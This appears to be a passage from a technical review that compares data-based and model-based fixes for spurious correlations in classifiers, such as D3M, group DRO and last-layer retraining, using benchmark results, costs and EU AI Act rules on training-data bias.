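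Just Train Twice uses a similar idea, but it has to stop training its first network before the network memorizes the exceptions. Here the first network can train for any length of time because it never trains on the examples that get the weights. On average, refitting added 6% to the computation required for standard training, while Just Train Twice added 205%.

At $\gamma = 4.4$ on Waterbirds, the four groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. But a fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so those 11 images received at least 15% of the weight. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.4%. It was 82.0% on CelebA, where many blond women are also badly predicted and greatly outnumber the blond men. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best weights from the predictions and class labels, and it could not balance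 CelebA's groups either. Refitting with the true group labels reached 86%.

Raising worst-group accuracy can greatly reduce average accuracy. On chest X-rays from two sources, worst-group accuracy for pneumonia rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

Automatic feature reweighting still uses group labels to choose its settings, though very few may be enough. With group labels for five Waterbirds validation images, it achieved nearly all of its full improvement. Deep feature reweighting, fitted to the same five images, did worse than standard training.

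### Two explanations that failed

The "free lunch" suggested that refitting might have an advantage that didn't come from the data. Hill and colleagues began with a hypothesis of this kind, which combined two known effects.

The first effect is neural collapse. When training continues long enough, a network can give all the training examples of a class nearly the same features, close to the class average. The larger groups dominate that average, so the last layer would learn to suit them. Held-out examples don't collapse like this, so a new last layer could still tell the groups apart. The second effect is that logistic regression tends to approach the maximum-margin boundary, which under some conditions is also the best boundary for the worst group.

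Hill and colleagues measured collapse by

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero if the features collapse. Storing the two matrices for the Waterbirds network would take 150 gigabytes, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which takes about two megabytes. Even after more than three times the usual amount of training, the measure had not approached zero on any of the four benchmarks.

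The maximum-margin explanation also failed. The new last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments. These correlations come from only three runs, so the slow convergence is the stronger evidence.

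### Varying the balance in both stages

Hill and colleagues then tested whether the balance of the held-out data explains the gains. They set the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, the networks without refitting also trained on the held-out data.

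Refitting clearly beat standard training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. A transformer, a different type of image network, showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. This fits the earlier finding by Qiao and colleagues that the best weights can be unequal.

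Worst-group accuracy with refitting was also highly correlated with accuracy without it, at 0.93 on average for Waterbirds and above 0.99 for CivilComments. The averages for CelebA and MultiNLI were lower, at 0.74 and 0.80, and one CelebA coefficient was only 0.35. Hill and colleagues report a coefficient for each held-out ratio, so each seems to be calculated from just five training ratios. These correlations mainly show that the balance of the training set still affects worst-group accuracy after refitting. The direct comparison of ratios is better evidence that the balance of the held-out data produces the gain.

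They also repeated the comparison with the benchmarks' natural group sizes. On all four benchmarks, refitting on equally skewed data without class balancing was either worse than standard training or within one standard deviation of it.

Much of the gain that LaBonte and colleagues found from refitting a single layer came from comparing it with a weak baseline. They had balanced the classes in the first stage by drawing examples of the smaller class more often, which can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments as training goes on. Refitting a single layer with balanced classes avoids this damage, and it roughly matched the accuracy of the best class-balanced network. On Waterbirds, the held-out data often came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. That could explain some of the gains, but not those found when the held-out data came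 from the training set itself. With a few combinations of balancing methods, refitting still beat every network that hadn't been refitted. Hill and colleagues suggest that those gains may depend on which examples were chosen for refitting.

### A change to the weights that depends on the data

Last-layer retraining therefore changes the model but gets most of its gain from balanced data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* lists deep feature reweighting among methods that modify the dataset.

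Refitting the last layer on the 532 balanced Waterbirds images alone gives it data with no correlation between bird and background, while the other layers keep what they learned from the full training set. If a developer instead added those images to the training set, the background would still match the bird in 90.5% of the pictures, down from 95%. Making the two backgrounds equally common for each kind of bird in the training set would take 4,315 new pictures of birds on the mismatched background.

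Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with retraining more of the network on the same balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Layers trained on the balanced data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| All layers, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |

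Training a whole network from random weights takes far more than a few hundred images, but few developers would do so when pretrained weights are available. Starting from ImageNet weights cuts the advantage of refitting to about four points. Group subsampling similarly reached 89.1% with 224 training images. Refitting therefore saves the most balanced data on tasks where no suitable pretrained network exists, provided that the skewed training set is large enough for a network to learn the core feature.

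### Editing a rule inside the network

A developer who knows which attribute misleads a network can also change the weights that respond to it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, do this with a single pair of images. For example, to stop snow on the road from confusing a classifier, they took a photograph of a police van and made a copy with snow on the road. They then changed one layer so that it would treat the snowy road like the ordinary one:

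1. Record the input to the layer at the snowy part of the altered image. These inputs are the keys.
2. Record the layer's output at the same place in the original image. These outputs are the values.
3. Change the layer's weights $W$ so that the keys produce the values, using an update of the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

The vector $d$ is the main direction of the keys, and $C$ summarizes the layer's usual inputs. The method searches for the vector $\Lambda$ that brings the output closest to the values. For any other input $k$, the update adds $\Lambda$ times the number $d^\top C^{-1}k$ to the layer's linear output. That number is small for most inputs unrelated to snowy roads, so the edit hardly affects them.

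The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the example showed only a police van. Further training on the same example did not reduce these errors. On 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, the edited model classified three fewer correctly than the original model.

In another test, a note reading "iPod" stuck to a household object made a classifier label the object an iPod. Editing the network to treat the word as blank space corrected all these errors. Further training corrected many of them but made the classifier worse in other ways, such as by linking the word to the class of the training example.

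Santurkar and colleagues measured the share of errors corrected rather than worst-group accuracy, so their results can't be ranked against the benchmark scores. Their method doesn't need group labels for training, but someone has to identify the misleading attribute and make an image that isolates it, which is easy for a paper note but much harder for gender in a photograph of a face.

### Switching off components

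Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, look for the harmful parts of a network automatically. Their method, COAR, applies the idea behind datamodels to a network's components, such as its image filters, instead of its training examples. It sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, records the margin on a test example, and repeats this many times. A linear regression then estimates each component's contribution $w_i$, so that the margin after switching off a set of components $S$ is approximately

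$$b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i.$$

For an ImageNet network with 22,720 filters, they used 100,000 random selections. Unlike the selections for datamodels, none of these required any training.

The editing procedure COAR-Edit uses the contributions to choose which components to switch off for a given goal. Shah and colleagues test five uses, including raising accuracy on weak groups. Suppose a filter contributes −0.3 to the average margin on blond men and +0.05 on everyone else. Switching it off should raise the average margin by 0.3 on blond men and lower it by 0.05 on everyone else. The developer needs labelled examples of blond men to calculate these averages, but doesn't need to know what the filter responds to, such as short hair.

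The sum assumes that components don't interact, just as D3M's sum assumes that training examples don't. Setting a filter to zero also gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the filter's estimated contribution includes the effect of that change.

### Removing a direction found by interpretability tools

Interpretability tools can locate a spurious attribute as a direction in a network's features. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a simple way to remove the attribute from a representation $z$ is to subtract its component along $v$:

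$$z' = z - (v^\top z)\,v.$$

For instance, if $v = (0,1)$ represents the background, projecting it out turns $(2,3)$ into $(2,0)$. A last layer can then no longer use anything stored in that direction. But if the direction also carries part of the core feature, the projection removes that too.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared three interpretability-based methods with deep feature reweighting and group DRO. P-ClArC removes a direction by projection. RR-ClArC keeps the direction but trains the network further, penalizing its sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered versions of training images to show which features change the network's answer and adds such images to the training set to break the correlation.

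The training and validation sets in these tests were both very small and had very strong correlations. The interpretability-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved performance most consistently. CFKD uses interpretability to decide what to add to the training data, so the most reliable method in this comparison was a data intervention. It was also the only one of the five that didn't need group labels. The automatic tool that supplied labels for the others worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. The validation sets also contained so few exceptions to these correlations that they were unreliable for choosing settings.

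## Comparing the two kinds of fix in accuracy, cost and access

The same method can score very differently from one paper to the next, so it is hard to tell from published scores whether changing the data or changing the model raises worst-group accuracy more. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent.

| Paper | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group subsampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
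|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0 | – | – | 91.4 | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 85.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | – | – | – | 92.9 |
| Jain and colleagues | 57.9 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 89.0 |
| Park and colleagues | – | – | – | 78.6 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2 | 86.7 | – | 89.9 | 92.9 |

Group DRO improves on standard training by 31.4 points in the first row but by only 1.6 in the second. The choice of baseline matters just as much for data interventions. D3M's score of 87.2% is 29 points above the standard-training result in its own paper, but less than 2 points above the one from Idrissi and colleagues.

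### Why the scores disagree

Jain and colleagues trained a smaller network than Idrissi and colleagues (ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50), for up to 20 epochs instead of 360. Idrissi and colleagues also used group labels to choose the settings and stopping point for every method, including standard training, whereas Jain and colleagues list standard training as using no group labels.

Choosing models without group labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 15.6 points on average over the four benchmarks of Idrissi and colleagues. If the drop was the same on Waterbirds, standard training would have reached about 70% there. Group labels would then account for a little more than half of the 27.6-point difference between the two papers, and the network and training settings for the rest.

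A developer who doesn't know which groups matter should expect a result closer to 57.9%, but one with group labels for the validation set can get much closer to 85.5% without any special method. The higher figure is the fairer baseline for D3M and last-layer retraining because they use the same labels.

A lack of validation labels can't explain group DRO's low score, because Jain and colleagues used them for that method. Too little training also seems an unlikely cause. They trained group DRO at a tenth of the learning rate they used for standard training, but group subsampling reached 85.5% at the same low rate with at most 140 updates, compared with about 3,000 for group DRO. The table may contain an error, because it gives group DRO and group reweighting the same balanced accuracy on Waterbirds (86.51%), although their worst-group accuracies differ by almost nine points.

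Comparing two methods within each paper removes some of these problems. On CelebA, group DRO beats group subsampling by 2.3 points in the results of Jain and colleagues and by 1.3 in those of Idrissi and colleagues. On MultiNLI, it leads by 9.9 and 9.1 points, respectively. The margins differ substantially only on Waterbirds, where subsampling leads by 13.0 points in one paper and 2.0 in the other.

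A single table can mix results from separate experiments. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO scores from earlier papers instead of training the models again. Jain and colleagues probably also copied their MultiNLI scores for three methods. Those entries have one decimal place, while the rest of their full table has two, and the scores for group DRO (77.7%) and last-layer retraining (74.7%) match the original papers. The same name can also refer to different methods. The "GroupDRO" in *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, trains on automatically discovered groups instead of true group labels.

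Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose the final model. Park and colleagues do this for every method they compare, which treats the methods equally but doesn't show how they would perform without the labels. The difference can be large. Choosing the model without group labels lowers Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 40 points.

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy also becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of eight groups, and the validation set has 25 examples of each. The standard error for one group is 8 points, so the lowest of the eight measured accuracies will be around 69% on average, and chance alone determines which group comes last. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark with varied groups, found that choosing settings by the average of the three worst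 groups gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set when there were many groups. In one such case, choosing by ordinary accuracy also did slightly better than choosing by the worst group.

Jain and colleagues' comparison of D3M with last-layer retraining is probably the fairest published test of the two kinds of fix, because both methods use group labels only for the validation set. D3M is ahead by 5.2 points on CelebA-Age, 1.6 on CelebA's blond-hair task and 1.3 on MultiNLI, and behind by 1.8 on Waterbirds. The comparison doesn't report how much results varied between runs. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation over five runs was often between 1 and 4 points, so only the CelebA-Age difference is large enough to be meaningful.

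Group DRO did better than D3M on two of the four tasks, and last-layer retraining did better on Waterbirds. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, therefore overstates the result when it reports that D3M was more accurate than methods that change a model's inner workings.

### Group DRO against last-layer retraining

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) applied group DRO and last-layer retraining to the same trained networks. Most of its datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. Two of the four groups each made up 1% of the images in the symmetric versions, and only one group was that small in the asymmetric versions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, using true group labels.

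| Label | Spurious attribute | Version | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background brightness | symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| | | asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling | opacity of a watermark | symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| | | asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond hair | gender | symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
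| | | asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | hospital | symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| | | asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | original data | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO was ahead in seven of the nine cases, with an average of 48.4% compared with 35.8% for last-layer retraining. Its advantage was smaller in the plain average of the four groups' accuracies, which Delzer and Bender used to choose settings. On that measure, it was ahead in five cases. (Their text names three datasets on which last-layer retraining did better, but their table shows four, and only two of these are among the three.)

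Last-layer retraining typically finished within a few epochs, whereas group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand. On such small datasets, no run took more than two hours. These epoch counts don't carry over to larger datasets. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the best group DRO run on CelebA took about 15 epochs.

The test put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend refitting on new images, but Delzer and Bender refitted on images from the training set so that every method would have the same data. They usually used 32 images, eight from each group. In most cases the network already labelled all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. Last-layer retraining beat the other methods on the follicle dataset, which had 93 images per group and where the network labelled only 81.6% of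 the images correctly before refitting.

Group DRO had a similar problem because it also started from networks that had already fitted most of their training data, but it could change every layer and use the whole training set. It is therefore the better of the two when a developer has very few examples of a group and can't hold any out, though the evidence is limited. The validation sets had only two images from each of the smallest groups, so measured accuracy on those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

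### When the customer controls only the data

Jain and colleagues argue that data interventions are more practical because they require no control over training. Zewe adds that this makes D3M easier to use and suitable for many types of model.

This is true only of the final training run, not of the work before it. The 100 half-data networks behind D3M's scores take as much training as 50 full runs, and D3M must then compute a gradient for every training and validation example on each network. Jain and colleagues trained their models on CelebA-Age for at most five epochs. At five epochs each, the 100 networks would need the equivalent of 250 passes through the training set, plus 100 for the gradients, compared with five for the final model.

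A customer who can only upload a dataset would have to train these stand-in networks themselves. If the networks are as good as the service's model, the customer may not need the service. If they are much smaller, their scores may not identify the examples that harm the larger model.

Group subsampling fits this situation better, provided the customer has group labels for the training set. It needs no stand-in model, and Idrissi and colleagues found that it depends less than group DRO on settings that the service would control.

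Just Train Twice could also run through such a service as two training jobs, without access to gradients. The customer would need the first model's predictions on the training set, control over the number of epochs, and group labels for the validation set to choose how many times to repeat each example the first model misclassified.

The case for changing the data therefore depends on what a particular service exposes:

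- If it accepts only a dataset, the customer can balance or relabel examples, or remove them.
- If it also lets the customer set the number of epochs, Just Train Twice becomes possible.
- If it accepts a custom loss and keeps group labels attached to the examples, the customer can use group DRO.
- If it returns the trained weights, the customer can refit the last layer on their own computer.

Someone who starts from a pretrained model can't change the data it was pretrained on. This matters because, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed on Waterbirds, much of what a fine-tuned model has learned can come from pretraining. Balancing the fine-tuning data can change how the model uses its features, but it may not add a core feature that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Choosing another pretrained model may then help more, and that counts as changing the model, even if the new model's advantage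 comes from better pretraining data.

Data interventions also require retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large. Refitting the last layer of a two-class ResNet-50 changes about 4,000 of its roughly 25 million weights. For a developer who already has a trained model and a balanced held-out set, refitting takes less work and computation than cleaning the dataset and retraining.

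### Reusing and inspecting a cleaned dataset

A cleaned dataset can be used to train several models, which could lower the cost of cleaning per model. How well this works depends on the kind of cleaning. Balancing the groups removes the correlation between the label and the attribute, whichever model trains on the data. Correcting a wrong label should also help most models. D3M's scores, by contrast, estimate how each example affects a particular type of network. For each image dataset, Jain and colleagues used the same architecture for every method, so their results don't show whether the cleaned sets would help a different architecture.

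A training set cleaned using one architecture's scores may not always help another architecture. Pan and colleagues found that the same mixes of groups gave different accuracies with a different network, and Sarridis and colleagues found that the effect of a dataset depended on the model's patch size. A developer could test this by calculating scores with one architecture, training another on the cleaned set, and comparing the results with those from training it on a set with the same number of examples removed at random.

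Fixes to the model can also rely on reusable data. Last-layer retraining needs a small set of examples with group labels, and the same set can be used to correct multiple networks.

A stronger argument for changing the data is that it allows inspection. Zewe quotes Hamidieh, one of D3M's developers, as saying that users can look at the flagged examples and check whether they fit what the model is supposed to learn. On CelebA-Age, this revealed many wrong labels. Group DRO's weights can show which group the model does poorly on, but not which individual examples are mislabeled.

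D3M removed about 10,000 images from CelebA-Age, which would take about 14 hours to look through at five seconds each. Zewe notes that finding an unknown bias by inspecting the images also requires some intuition about which groups to look for, and the researchers had not yet studied how well people do this. A reviewer who approves every removal still doesn't know what the new model has learned.

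Some changes to the model also allow inspection. Qiao and colleagues showed this by looking at the examples their method weighted most heavily.

### Combining the two

A developer can combine the two kinds of fix, since changing the data leaves the training procedure alone. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, SAGE, which combines generated training images with a refitted last layer, beat the better of its two parts by 0.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.1 on CelebA and 5.7 on MetaShift. These gains are much smaller than the sum of the parts' separate improvements, because both parts reduce reliance on the same spurious attribute. *Beyond Metadata* describes Qiao and colleagues' method as combining last-layer retraining with reweighting by influence. That method also beat ordinary last-layer retraining, by one point on average.

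Combining methods can also do harm, as Schrouff and colleagues found when they combined balanced reviews with a penalty on the spurious attribute. If a developer combines D3M with last-layer retraining and uses the same validation images to score the training examples, refit the last layer and choose the settings, the final validation accuracy will be inflated. The developer should therefore divide the images between these tasks.

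### What group labels cost

Group labels make both kinds of fix easier, but labelling can cost more than the extra computation. At five seconds an image, recording the gender of everyone in CelebA would take about 226 hours for the training set and 28 for the validation set. The difference favors methods that need only validation labels, such as D3M and last-layer retraining, over group subsampling and group DRO.

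A developer can reduce the annotation work by using the class labels they already have. An annotator would need to check about 11,700 random training images to find 100 blond men, but about 1,750 if they checked only images already labelled blond.

Automatic labels are cheaper but can be badly wrong. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the parts a network relied on. It worked almost perfectly when the spurious attribute was background brightness. For one of the small watermark groups, only 20% of its labels were correct, and for gender in CelebA it produced nothing usable. Even for usable labels, a person usually had to mark out the clusters.

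Wrong group labels can make a fix worse than doing nothing. On the asymmetric tissue images, group DRO reached 75.6% with true labels but only 38.6% with labels from SpRAy, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. Last-layer retraining fell only from 60.5% to 57.5% with the same switch in labels. There were few validation images, so some of this difference could be chance.

Methods without group labels may need a different kind of human work. CFKD, which generates altered images, needs a teacher to judge whether each altered image still belongs to its original class. Delzer and Bender generated four images for each original, so a human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. They used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher instead, but a developer who had such a network would not need the fix. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent test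 of its lead over the other methods would be useful.

### European law on training data

European Union law will require companies to examine the training data of some AI systems for bias. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must also have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, restates the duty to address bias.

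The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as those in Annex I, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

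A provider has these duties whichever kind of fix it chooses. One that trains with group DRO still has to examine its data, so it already does part of the work of a data intervention. But the duties don't require equal group shares or set a minimum worst-group accuracy. A provider that subsamples to equalize the groups might have to explain why its training set still represents the people it will use the system on. Technical standards could make this clearer, but the European Parliament reports that only one of the standards for the Act had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

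The law also affects group labels. Some of them reveal what European law calls special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, although they are still personal data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces a new article that lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they meet several conditions:

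- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse, protects the data and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

Developers and users of other AI systems may do the same under these conditions, but the article doesn't require it. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, as the National Law Review reported.

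These conditions probably favour methods that use few group labels. If labels on a validation set are enough, a provider would find it harder to argue that it must record the ethnicity of everyone in the training set. The conditions also favour subsampling over group DRO when an outside service does the training, because a provider can balance the data on its own computers and remove the group labels before uploading it, whereas group DRO needs the labels during training. The balanced dataset also remains usable after the provider deletes the labels. But testing a later model on each group would require labels again, so deleting them makes long-term monitoring harder with either kind of fix.

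### Which fix suits which situation

The table matches common situations to the fix that the evidence favours.

| What the developer can change | Group labels available | Fix to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the uploaded dataset | training and validation | group subsampling | discards most of the data if one group is tiny |
| The uploaded dataset and number of epochs | validation | Just Train Twice | copies wrong labels too |
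| The dataset, with enough computing power for stand-in models | validation | D3M | scores may not suit a different architecture |
| The whole training procedure | training and validation | group DRO, with group subsampling as a baseline | needs strong regularization or early stopping |
| The last layer of a trained model | validation, with enough examples of every group | last-layer retraining on balanced held-out data | can't add a core feature that the network lacks |
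| The weights of a trained model | none, but the misleading attribute is known and easy to isolate in an image | editing the rule inside the network | hard for attributes such as gender |
| The dataset or the training procedure | none | class balancing, with settings chosen by the worst class | doesn't remove the spurious correlation |
| Which new examples to collect | enough to show which group does badly | more examples of that group, if its own examples help it | won't fix poor measurements or wrong labels |
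| Only which finished model to use | test set | the model with the best worst-group accuracy | small test groups make the ranking noisy |
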